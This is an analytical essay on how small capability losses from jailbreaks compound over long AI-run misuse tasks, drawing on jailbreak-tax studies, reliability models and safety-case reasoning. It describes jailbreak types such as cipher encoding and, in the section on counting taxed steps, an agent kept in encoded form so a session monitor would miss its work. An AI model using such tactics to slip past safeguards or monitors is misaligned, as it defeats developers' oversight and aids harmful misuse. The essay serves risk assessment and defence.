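# How small capability losses from jailbreaks add up over long AI-run misuse tasks

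## The question and the terms it needs

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to answer or act when its safeguards would otherwise make it refuse. Many jailbreaks also make the model somewhat worse at the task. Researchers have measured this loss mostly on single questions, but someone misusing an AI system may want it to carry out a long task, such as breaking into a company's network and stealing files. Whether a small loss on each step becomes a large loss on the whole task depends on what happens when a step goes wrong.

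The same small capability loss can have very different effects on a long task, depending on whether failed steps can be redone. Suppose a harmful workflow has 30 steps, and the model gets each step right 98% of the time normally and 96% of the time under a jailbreak. If every step must succeed the first time, the jailbreak cuts the model's chance of completing the workflow nearly in half, from 55% to 29%. If the model, or the person running it, can spot each failed step and redo it, the model finishes in either case, and the jailbreak only raises the average number of attempts by about 2%, from 30.6 to 31.3.

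These figures are fictional. The 30-step workflow is the running example, but steps in real workflows differ in difficulty, and some mistakes are much easier to spot than others.

### Models, agents and safeguards

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and responds to text with text of its own, such as an answer, an essay or computer code. Connecting the model to tools makes it an agent. The model writes out an action, such as a web search or a command to run on a computer, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next action. One round of this is a turn, and an agent may take many turns on one task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field with contributions from over 100 experts, stress that agents pursue goals "with little to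 no human oversight". The loop matters more for the present question because an agent receives the result of each action before it takes the next, which gives it at least a chance to find out that something went wrong, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

A safeguard here means a technical measure that developers use to try to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. This is the kind of safeguard covered by the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs, called classifiers, read the model's inputs and outputs and block anything harmful. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return under another name.

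Safeguards can block the use of an ability without removing it. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners may use, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 still has the same underlying abilities in those areas as Mythos 5.

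A jailbreak is a way past the barrier, or past one layer of it. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, cover only the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, not the classifiers that add further protection to the deployed product. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, ranging from role-play to messages in cipher. Such jailbreaks might reduce a model's ability, since a model that must decode a question before answering it has more to do than one that reads it in plain English.

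To measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability, one needs to know how well the model can do the task without it. Testing an ordinary model doesn't show this, because it refuses harmful tasks. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer all requests. When Anthropic tested whether its Opus 5 model could run an online influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability required, while the fully trained model kept refusing. Only the helpful-only result is evidence about capability. The 98% in the running example is best read as the success rate of a helpful-only version, since the safeguarded model should refuse to start.

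In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) obtained a baseline in a different way. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, jailbroke the models, and compared their accuracy with what the same models had scored before they were made to refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost. It counts only the cases where the jailbroken model gave an answer, so it measures the quality of the work after a jailbreak succeeds, and a jailbreak that rarely succeeds can still have a low tax. An agent that complies for ten steps and refuses at the eleventh is a separate problem for the attacker, and the running example leaves it out.

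Retention is the success rate with the jailbreak divided by the success rate without it, and it is often handier to use than the tax. In the running example, retention on a single step is 96 divided by 98, or about 98%. If every step must succeed the first time, retention on the whole workflow is 29.4 divided by 54.5 (the 29% and 55% before rounding), or about 54%. The tax is therefore about 2% on each step and 46% on the workflow. If the attacker can redo failed steps for as long as it takes, retention on the workflow is 100%, and the jailbreak adds only a little extra work.

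### Steps and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call a task long-horizon when it requires many steps, and measure its length by the number of steps. They separate planning, deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, carrying them out. In their example of an agent that books a flight, a sensible plan is easy to write down: check the times, baggage allowance and reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. An agent with a perfect plan can still misread the ninth flight's departure time. A jailbreak could in principle damage planning, execution or both, but a test that supplies the plan detects only damage to execution.

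Here, a step is a part of a workflow that must come out right for the whole to succeed. An agent may take dozens of actions over several turns to complete one step, and some of those actions may not affect the outcome. The same workflow can be divided into steps in different ways. Pairing the steps in the running example would give 15 longer steps, each of which the model gets right about 96% of the time without the jailbreak, and the chance of completing the workflow would still be 55%. A per-step success rate therefore means little without knowing how many steps there are and where each one begins and ends.

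Per-step success is the probability that a step is correct, given that all earlier steps were correct. Sinha and colleagues use a slightly different measure, step accuracy, which counts a step as correct if the model updates its running result correctly, even if an earlier mistake had already made that result wrong. The two measures agree until the first mistake. After that, a model can keep taking accurate steps from a wrong result, which doesn't help an attacker unless the original mistake is discovered.

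### Why the answer matters

Before a capable model is released, its developer has to judge how much harm people could do with it, as does any government that tests the model or regulates the developer. They can set out that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. If jailbroken models do noticeably worse work than helpful-only ones, a safety case might include a correspondingly lower estimate of the risk, because the attackers who get past the safeguards will get poorer work from the model.

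The discount matters because safeguards do not stop every jailbreak. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole domain of harmful questions. They did find narrower ones, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a more powerful method of attack. Better safeguards may make the quality of jailbroken work more important because, as Zhu and colleagues observe, they push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks, which earlier research had linked to large capability losses.

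Clymer and colleagues show where such a discount would enter the calculation. In their example, a team of testers tries to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives. The grades and the hours the testers spent go into an estimate of how far the safeguards reduce the risk. Suppose that the jailbroken answers average 0.98, and that a grade can be read as the chance of getting a step right relative to the helpful-only model. Treating the jailbroken model as 2% less dangerous would be roughly correct for an attacker who can redo failed steps, but it would greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who needs 30 good answers in a row. The grades alone don't show which case applies, although Clymer and colleagues are concerned with long tasks, since they define a misuse attempt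 as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Anthropic also had these long tasks in mind when it introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025. The protections were meant to block help with "extended, end-to-end" workflows for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yet the evidence on how much jailbreaks reduce a model's capability comes largely from short tests. The main results of Zhu and colleagues, for example, come from multiple-choice science questions, with one preliminary experiment on an agent. They conclude that a risk assessment should not discount the help a jailbroken model can give unless someone has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task together. That rule is sound, but an assessor who has only the short tests still has no way to reason about the long task.

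A developer who assumes that a jailbroken agent will fail at long tasks may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Assuming instead that a jailbroken agent is always as capable as a helpful-only one can lead a developer to withhold useful abilities from many honest users. Anthropic has pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Any such description would presumably include the jailbreak's effect on long tasks.

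### Two expectations

A common argument is that errors multiply over a long task. If every step must come out right, a loss too small to notice on one question becomes a serious handicap over 30, and the gap between the jailbroken agent and the helpful-only one widens as the task gets longer. If the most serious harms take long and intricate work, this loss would protect most against those harms. Sinha and colleagues state the assumptions behind the simplest form of this argument: the model's accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened at the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. They adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and say that real models may depart from both.

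There is some support for the worry about uncorrected mistakes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that were difficult for leading systems. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that damage from jailbreaks in particular might compound because handling a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for multi-stage reasoning. Small slips would then carry forward from one stage to the next.

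The opposite expectation is that agents repair their errors and attackers try again. A program that will not run produces an error message, which an agent can use to rewrite it. If the whole attempt fails, the attacker can start another, and a 29% chance of success would not do much to deter someone who can afford several runs. Jailbreak testing already allows for retries. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. Those attempts are meant to get past refusals, but an attacker can be just as persistent about the work that follows. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. It is hard to believe that an agent could do this if its first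 error always made the whole task fail.

OpenAI's description is of the model's full ability, however, and a jailbroken agent may not keep all of it. Some mistakes also produce no error message. A wrong figure early in a long calculation may look just like a right one, and an intruder who sets off an alarm may get no second try. Both expectations could therefore be correct, for different tasks. Much depends on whether failures are visible, how easily the attacker can redo the work, and whether the jailbreak makes the model worse at noticing mistakes as well as avoiding them. The running example assumes that noticing is unaffected, since the attacker who redoes failed steps spots every one of them even under the jailbreak. If the jailbroken agent overlooked some of its failures, the jailbreak would do more than add 2% to the work, because some runs would fail without anyone knowing which step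 to redo.

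## How much capability a jailbreak costs on a single task

Nikolić and colleagues calculate the jailbreak tax with this formula:

jailbreak tax = (baseline utility − jailbroken utility) / baseline utility

Utility is the share of questions that the model gets right, and the baseline is its original score.

Jailbroken utility counts only the questions that the model did not refuse. Suppose a model normally gets 90 out of 100 questions right. Under a jailbreak, it refuses 50 and gets 40 of the other 50 right. Its jailbroken utility is 80%, so the tax is 11% relative to its normal 90%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, utility would be 40% and the tax 56%. This larger figure combines refusals with wrong answers, which an attacker would handle differently. The attacker can see a refusal and try again, but may not notice a wrong answer.

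Leaving out refusals can also distort the comparison, because the baseline covers all 100 questions and the jailbroken score covers only 50. If the model mostly refuses the harder questions, the ones it answers are easier than average, and the calculated tax is too small.

### Early measurements

Researchers began to measure the quality of jailbroken answers because published success rates looked too high. Many papers counted a jailbreak as a success whenever the model did not refuse, however useless its answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one attack with a reported 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They devised a score that gives a refusal zero and grades any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. Most of the 37 jailbreaks they tested did much worse on this score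 than the papers introducing them suggested.

A low score could mean that the model was still partly refusing, or that the jailbreak had made it less able. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish these. In the first, they gave 313 jailbroken forbidden questions to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers such questions anyway, so differences in its scores had to come from ability. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that overcame refusals best tended to damage the answers most. Another version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's MMLU score from 78% to 35%, a relative drop of 55%, even after excluding responses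 that did not choose an option.

Neither experiment jailbroke a model that was refusing, and the Dolphin result relied on another language model to grade the answers. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by putting harmless maths and biology questions to models they had instructed or trained to refuse those subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, they instead reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, which made the model refuse without added instructions or training. Strange wording alone might confuse a model, so for the baseline they used its answers to versions that mentioned unicorns and magic potions.

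The eight jailbreaks tested reduced model accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 92%. LLaMA 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, normally got 94% of grade-school maths problems right. The most damaging jailbreak cut that score by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy, so teaching it to refuse had not damaged its ability. The largest loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. How often a jailbreak got past refusals was a poor guide to how much it reduced accuracy.

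Nikolić and colleagues found no clear increase in the share of accuracy lost to jailbreaks as problems got harder, from grade-school arithmetic to the hardest of five levels of competition mathematics. The most damaging jailbreak removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy at the hardest level, but it removed even more on the grade-school problems. Most jailbreaks also reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in the three LLaMA models they compared, the largest of which was about 50 times the size of the smallest.

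### Claude models in 2026

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about stronger models in May 2026. They tested their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They then tested Opus 4.6 again at maximum thinking effort, so that it reasoned at length before answering. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, rather than from academic papers.

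The questions were harmless and came from five multiple-choice benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, WMDP Bio tests knowledge related to biological weapons, and VCT Text covers virology. ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and CloningScenarios has long problems about copying and joining pieces of DNA.

For every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as asking for an explanation first or having the model criticise its own reasoning, and kept the best score. They did the same for the baseline. No single way of asking was best in more than about a fifth of the combinations, and using only one would have lowered the jailbroken scores by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. The results therefore apply to an attacker who knows which way of asking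 works best in each case. Zhu and colleagues could work this out because they had the correct answers, which a real attacker often will not have.

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy under the jailbreaks, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. In percentage points, the average drop went from 20.4 to 7.1. The results for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking were as follows, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all 28 jailbreaks:

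| Benchmark | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |

Nearly two thirds of the 7.7% average loss comes from CloningScenarios. Without that benchmark, the average would be 3.5%. CloningScenarios seems to have only about 33 questions, a number that fits all the reported baseline scores. If so, the 97.0% baseline score means 32 right and one wrong, and two more mistakes would have cut the measured loss from 24.5% to about 19.5%. The loss on CloningScenarios is probably real, since every other model also did noticeably worse on it under jailbreaks, but its exact size is uncertain.

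The CloningScenarios results also show that a model can become more useful to an attacker while its tax goes up. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%, but it raised the baseline more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the tax rose from 17% to about 25%. An attacker cares about the jailbroken accuracy, and on all five benchmarks the jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from 2025, without a jailbreak.

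The average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. For each model, many jailbreaks caused almost no loss of capability and a few caused a large loss. Stronger models had more jailbreaks that caused almost no loss. Anthropic's current classifiers would stop most of the 28, so the average includes losses from attacks that would fail anyway. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest known attack on those classifiers.

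Zhu and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions in the whole benchmark, so a refusal or an unreadable answer counts as a mistake. The figures are therefore not exactly the tax that Nikolić and colleagues defined. If there were many refusals or unreadable answers, the loss in quality alone would be smaller than the figures suggest.

Stronger models lost less capability in this study but not in the earlier one, and the kind of jailbreak may be part of the reason. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in this study disguise the question in some kind of code. When Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of GPQA transcripts, they found that models did much better when they had decoded the question. Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. The jailbreaks that reduced capability most in the earlier study did not encode the question, so better decoding would not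 have helped.

The two studies may also have tested models in different ranges of ability. The largest LLaMA model scored 83% on biology questions from WMDP without a jailbreak, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, at 82%. The tests were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the jailbreak tax could start to fall only once models are stronger than those Nikolić and colleagues tested.

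### Reasoning and the length of the jailbreak

Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that only require recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing the accuracy of models without a jailbreak when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, about 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT Text, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio.

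Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking generally lost more capability on benchmarks that needed more reasoning. The rank correlation between need for reasoning and loss was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which did badly on every benchmark, probably because it often failed to decode the question.

The correlation of 0.90 rests on only five benchmarks. Five benchmarks can be ranked in 120 different orders, and five of those would match the reasoning ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time, or 8% if an equally close match to the reverse order would also have counted as a finding. The three models with the high correlation aren't independent confirmations, since they come from one company and answered the same questions. The correlation is also weaker for the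 most capable configuration, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. It is only 0.60 when calculated from the averages in the table above, because GPQA Diamond needs the most reasoning but showed a smaller loss than VCT Text.

The benchmarks differ in subject and question length as well as in how much reasoning they require, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, not conclusive. The pattern need not conflict with the earlier finding that jailbreaks did not reduce performance more on harder mathematics problems. Even the easy problems in that comparison were grade-school word problems, which take some reasoning and not just recall.

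There is better evidence that longer jailbreaks reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues counted how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, each jailbreak added to a question. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the rank correlation between added tokens and lost accuracy was 0.69, which would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The correlation also held separately among jailbreaks that use a code (0.59) and those that don't (0.72), so it doesn't just reflect a difference between the two groups. It was strongest on GPQA Diamond (0.85) and weakest on CloningScenarios (0.41), where the questions are already long and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens.

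Zhu and colleagues found that the strangeness of a jailbroken question, measured by how predictable its text was to Sonnet 4.5, made no significant difference to the capability loss once they had accounted for length. These results don't prove that the extra text causes the loss, since longer jailbreaks may also be more complicated in other ways.

### Errors and lucky guesses

A small loss of accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative loss of 5.5%, but its error rate rose by two thirds, from 7.6% to 12.7%. The higher the baseline accuracy, the more a given loss of accuracy multiplies the errors. On CloningScenarios, where the baseline is nearly perfect, losing about a quarter of the accuracy means roughly nine times as many errors. In the running example, a drop from 98% to 96% removes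 only 2% of the successes but doubles the failures.

Multiple-choice questions also make losses look smaller than they are, because a model that has no idea of the answer will still sometimes pick the right one. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It will then score k + (1 − k)/4. Working backwards from a score to k, and then taking the loss in k, gives a corrected tax:

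corrected tax = (baseline score − jailbroken score) / (baseline score − 25%)

As a share of the model's accuracy above random guessing, the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking on GPQA Diamond is 5.1 divided by 67.4, or about 7.6%, instead of 5.5%. (The model's baseline error rate is also 7.6%, by coincidence.) On WMDP Bio, the same adjustment raises the loss from 2.3% to 3.2%.

Correcting for guessing makes a bigger difference for weaker models, whose scores are closer to chance. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1% on GPQA Diamond, a loss of 39% before the correction and 64% after it. The correction therefore widens the gap in losses between the weakest and strongest Claude models. GPT-4's score on MMLU fell from 78% to 35%, and the correction raises that loss from 55% to 81%.

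Guessing also makes benchmarks harder to compare. If a jailbreak reduced LLaMA 3.1 70B to pure guessing on four-option biology questions, the model would still get a quarter of them right, and its measured jailbreak tax would be only 68%. On the maths problems, where it has to produce a number, the tax from guessing could be close to 100%.

The correction is only approximate. A model that cannot answer a question may still rule out one or two of the options, so its guesses are better than random and the corrected loss is too small. In half of the ways Zhu and colleagues posed the questions, the model saw the answer options in plain text even if the jailbreak had encoded the question, which would have made it easier to rule some out. But a jailbroken model that refuses or gives an unreadable answer has no chance of a lucky guess, so the correction subtracts points it never gained and makes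 the loss too large. The corrected figure is probably still the better guide for an attacker, since real tasks rarely offer four options to choose from.

### Other models and harmful questions

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They expect the general trends to hold for other companies' models and ask others to check. No such replication seems to have been published by early December 2026, so the claim that jailbreaks reduce capability less as models improve rests on one company's study of its own models, and the earlier evidence from LLaMA suggests the opposite.

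*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares models from several companies by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. It estimates the cost at under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These costs don't measure how much worse a model's work becomes once it is jailbroken. However, FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would be good material for measuring that loss in models from companies other than Anthropic.

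Another limitation is that Zhu and colleagues tested models on harmless biology questions and assumed that the losses on harmful ones would be similar. A jailbroken model may answer harmless questions as well as it can but give vague or incomplete answers to dangerous ones, in which case the loss on harmful work would be larger than the loss measured on the benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues proposed that developers give researchers access to helpful-only models to measure the loss on harmful tasks with checkable results, for instance in cybersecurity.

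Choosing an answer is also a much narrower task than anything an agent does. The few tests on agents gave conflicting results. Jailbroken agents lost little capability on a benchmark called AgentHarm but a lot in a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

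## Multiplying success across steps

The simplest way to get from the loss on one question to the loss on a long task is to multiply. Suppose that a workflow has n steps, that all of them must come out right, and that nobody repairs a failure. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds once the first has. Carrying this on through all n steps gives:

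chance of completing the workflow = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that one step succeeds. If all n steps have the same p, the product is pⁿ. In the running example, 0.98³⁰ is 0.545, which rounds to the 55% figure.

The product doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each p is the probability of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Independence matters when someone measures the steps separately, for instance on unrelated exam questions, and multiplies the results. This assumes that a model that has completed nine steps has the same chance on the tenth as a model that starts there.

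### Missiles and O-rings

Engineers call this a series model, because the system works only if every part works. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. The first ten missiles all failed, exploding on the launch pad or falling into the English Channel, even though the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The team called in a mathematician, Robert Lusser, who worked out that such a system's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. A missile with many good parts can therefore still be unreliable. The rule is sometimes called Lusser's law, although NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship engineering command, credits the theory to Erich Pieruschka.

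The rule suits a missile, which nobody can repair in flight. In *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, the US standards agency NIST likewise applies its series model only to non-repairable systems.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic theory on the same multiplication. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. If making something takes n tasks, and the worker at each task preserves a share q of its value, output is proportional to qⁿ, so small differences in skill make large differences in output.

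In this theory, a q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. A jailbreak could likewise cause occasional failures or slightly poorer work at every step, and the expected value of the result would be the same either way. Kremer also shows that more skilled workers take on processes with more tasks. By the same logic, an attacker whose agent is slightly weakened by a jailbreak might choose a shorter attack, so some of the capability loss could lead to less ambitious attacks instead of failed ones.

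### What a tax does to the product

Suppose that a jailbreak multiplies the success rate of each step it affects by a retention r, and that it affects k of the n steps. Dividing the jailbroken product by the normal one cancels every p and leaves:

retention on the whole workflow = rᵏ

In the running example, r is 0.96 divided by 0.98 and k is 30, which gives the 54% retention on the whole workflow. If r differs between steps, the workflow's retention is the product of the affected steps' retentions. For a given r, retention doesn't depend on the model's normal success rate, so a 2% tax on each of 30 steps cuts the chance of success by the same proportion for a poor model as for an excellent one.

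The effect on the horizon, the longest task an agent can complete with a given probability s, does depend on how good the model was to begin with. Setting pⁿ equal to s and solving for n gives the horizon:

horizon = ln s / ln p

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula assuming constant accuracy and no self-correction. In the running example, the jailbreak cuts the 50% horizon from about 34 steps to 17, and the 80% horizon from about 11 to between five and six. When the error rate e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by e. Doubling a small error rate therefore roughly halves the horizon at any success level.

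The table below applies a 2% tax to three models of different reliability:

| Per-step success without a jailbreak | 50% horizon without a jailbreak | 50% horizon with a 2% tax | Retention on a 30-step workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 5.5 steps | 55% |
| 98% | 34 steps | 17 steps | 55% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 33 steps | 55% |

The most reliable model loses 95% of its horizon because a 2% tax is about 20 times its normal error rate. The least reliable model already fails so often that the tax barely shortens its horizon.

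A jailbreak might multiply every model's error rate by the same factor, rather than reduce every model's success rate by the same proportion. If it doubled the error rate, the third model would go from one error in 1,000 steps to two. Its horizon would halve to about 346 steps, and it would retain 97% of its chance of completing the 30-step workflow. The tests by Zhu and colleagues can't show which assumption fits better for steps that a model almost never gets wrong, because the highest baseline score in those tests is 97%.

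Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the 50% horizon on software tasks was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, halving a model's horizon would set it back by about seven months of progress. METR measures horizons by how long the tasks take human experts, though, not by counting steps.

### Putting in the benchmark figures

The next table treats each benchmark question as one step and uses the average losses Zhu and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. The last column shows how often the model would complete 30 such steps without a jailbreak.

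| Benchmark | Retention on one question | Retention over 10 steps | Retention over 30 steps | Success over 30 steps without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0005% |
| WMDP Bio | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 9% |
| VCT Text | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.005% |
| CloningScenarios | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 40% |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a jailbreak seriously impairs a model on most long tasks. A loss of 2.3% per question on WMDP Bio compounds to a loss of about half over 30 questions, and the loss on CloningScenarios is nearly total.

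The last column is a reason to doubt that reading. If workflow steps were as hard as GPQA questions, the model would complete a 30-step task only 9% of the time even without a jailbreak. If they were as hard as ProtocolQA questions, where a jailbreak doesn't lower the model's accuracy, it would complete the task only about five times in a million attempts. Agents that fail this often would be useless for long tasks with or without a jailbreak.

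Most steps in a real workflow are much easier than these questions, which examiners choose because many people get them wrong. Many steps are as simple as opening a file, installing a program or copying a result into the next command, and an agent can look up facts it doesn't know. A typical step probably succeeds well over 92% of the time, and a jailbreak probably lowers that rate by a smaller share than it lowers benchmark accuracy. Raising the benchmark retention to the 30th power therefore probably overstates the loss. This is uncertain because Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy on easy maths problems by about as large a share as on hard ones.

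Averaging over jailbreaks also makes the loss look larger. An attacker would normally use one jailbreak for the whole workflow rather than a random one for each step. Suppose three quarters of jailbreaks cause no loss and the rest reduce the model's ability by 22% per step. The average retention on one step is then 0.945, as on GPQA Diamond, and raising it to the 30th power gives 0.18. But three quarters of the attackers would keep all of the model's ability, so the true average retention over 30 steps is about 0.75. The real losses were similarly uneven. An attacker who can choose a jailbreak would do better still. With the strongest known attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which reduces ability by about 2% per question, retention would be 0.82 over 10 steps and 0.55 over 30.

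Lucky guesses bias the figures in the other direction. Correcting for guessing among four options lowers retention over 30 steps from 0.49 to 0.37 on WMDP Bio, and from 0.18 to 0.09 on GPQA Diamond. This correction matters less than the difficulty of the questions, but it shows how sensitive the result is to small changes in retention per step. Changing that by one percentage point changes retention over 30 steps by about a quarter.

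### Counting the taxed steps

The exponent in the retention formula counts only the steps that the jailbreak affects. Much of a harmful workflow looks like ordinary work, such as setting up a server, translating a document or tidying a spreadsheet. No safeguard would block a request for one of these tasks by itself, so the attacker can do the task without a jailbreak or give it to a different model.

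Suppose only five of the 30 steps in the running example need the jailbreak. The chance of completing the workflow is then 0.98²⁵ × 0.96⁵, or 49%, compared with 55% without the jailbreak and 29% when it affects every step. Retention on the whole workflow rises from 54% to 90%.

However, the five steps that need a jailbreak are unlikely to be typical. Safeguards target the parts of a workflow where a model's help is most dangerous, and many of these need expert reasoning, which jailbreaks seem to harm more than recall. If performance on each of the five steps fell as much as it does on GPQA questions, the workflow would retain 75% of its normal chance of success. If it fell as much as it does on CloningScenarios questions, the workflow would retain 24%, which is worse than a 2% tax on all 30 steps. An assessor therefore needs to know the tax on the few steps that safeguards block, which an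 average over all the steps would hide.

Separating the steps is not always possible. An agent that works through the whole task in one session carries the jailbreak through every step, and a harmless step may look suspicious next to the harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues met this problem when they adapted jailbreaks to an agent. Given an encoded request, the agent decoded it once and did the rest of the work in plain language. A monitor reading the session would have caught the plain-language work, so they instructed the agent to keep using the encoding throughout, which exposes every step to the capability loss.

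Even small losses on routine steps then add up. Suppose that 25 routine steps each lose 2.3%, as on WMDP Bio, and five hard steps each lose 5.5%, as on GPQA Diamond. The routine steps alone would reduce retention to 55%, and the hard steps alone to 75%. Together they would reduce it to 42%. A defender who can watch the whole session may therefore increase the capability loss from a jailbreak without blocking any more requests, because the attacker has to keep up the disguise even during steps that wouldn't otherwise need it.

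### Staged models of misuse

Risk researchers already multiply probabilities across the stages of an attack. The nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains that each model estimates yearly damage from the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success does.

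To estimate the chance of success, each attack model divides an attack into tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. The tactics come from a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, which lists 14. Each model includes only those at which a failure would end the attack, so all of them must succeed, and it counts each one as either a success or a failure. Experts estimate the chance that each tactic succeeds if the previous one did, and multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

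If an attacker uses one tactic several times, the experts give a single probability that covers every use. This keeps the model small, but it would make a jailbreak tax hard to include, because an expert would have to judge how the tax compounds within each tactic before the model multiplied the tactics' probabilities together.

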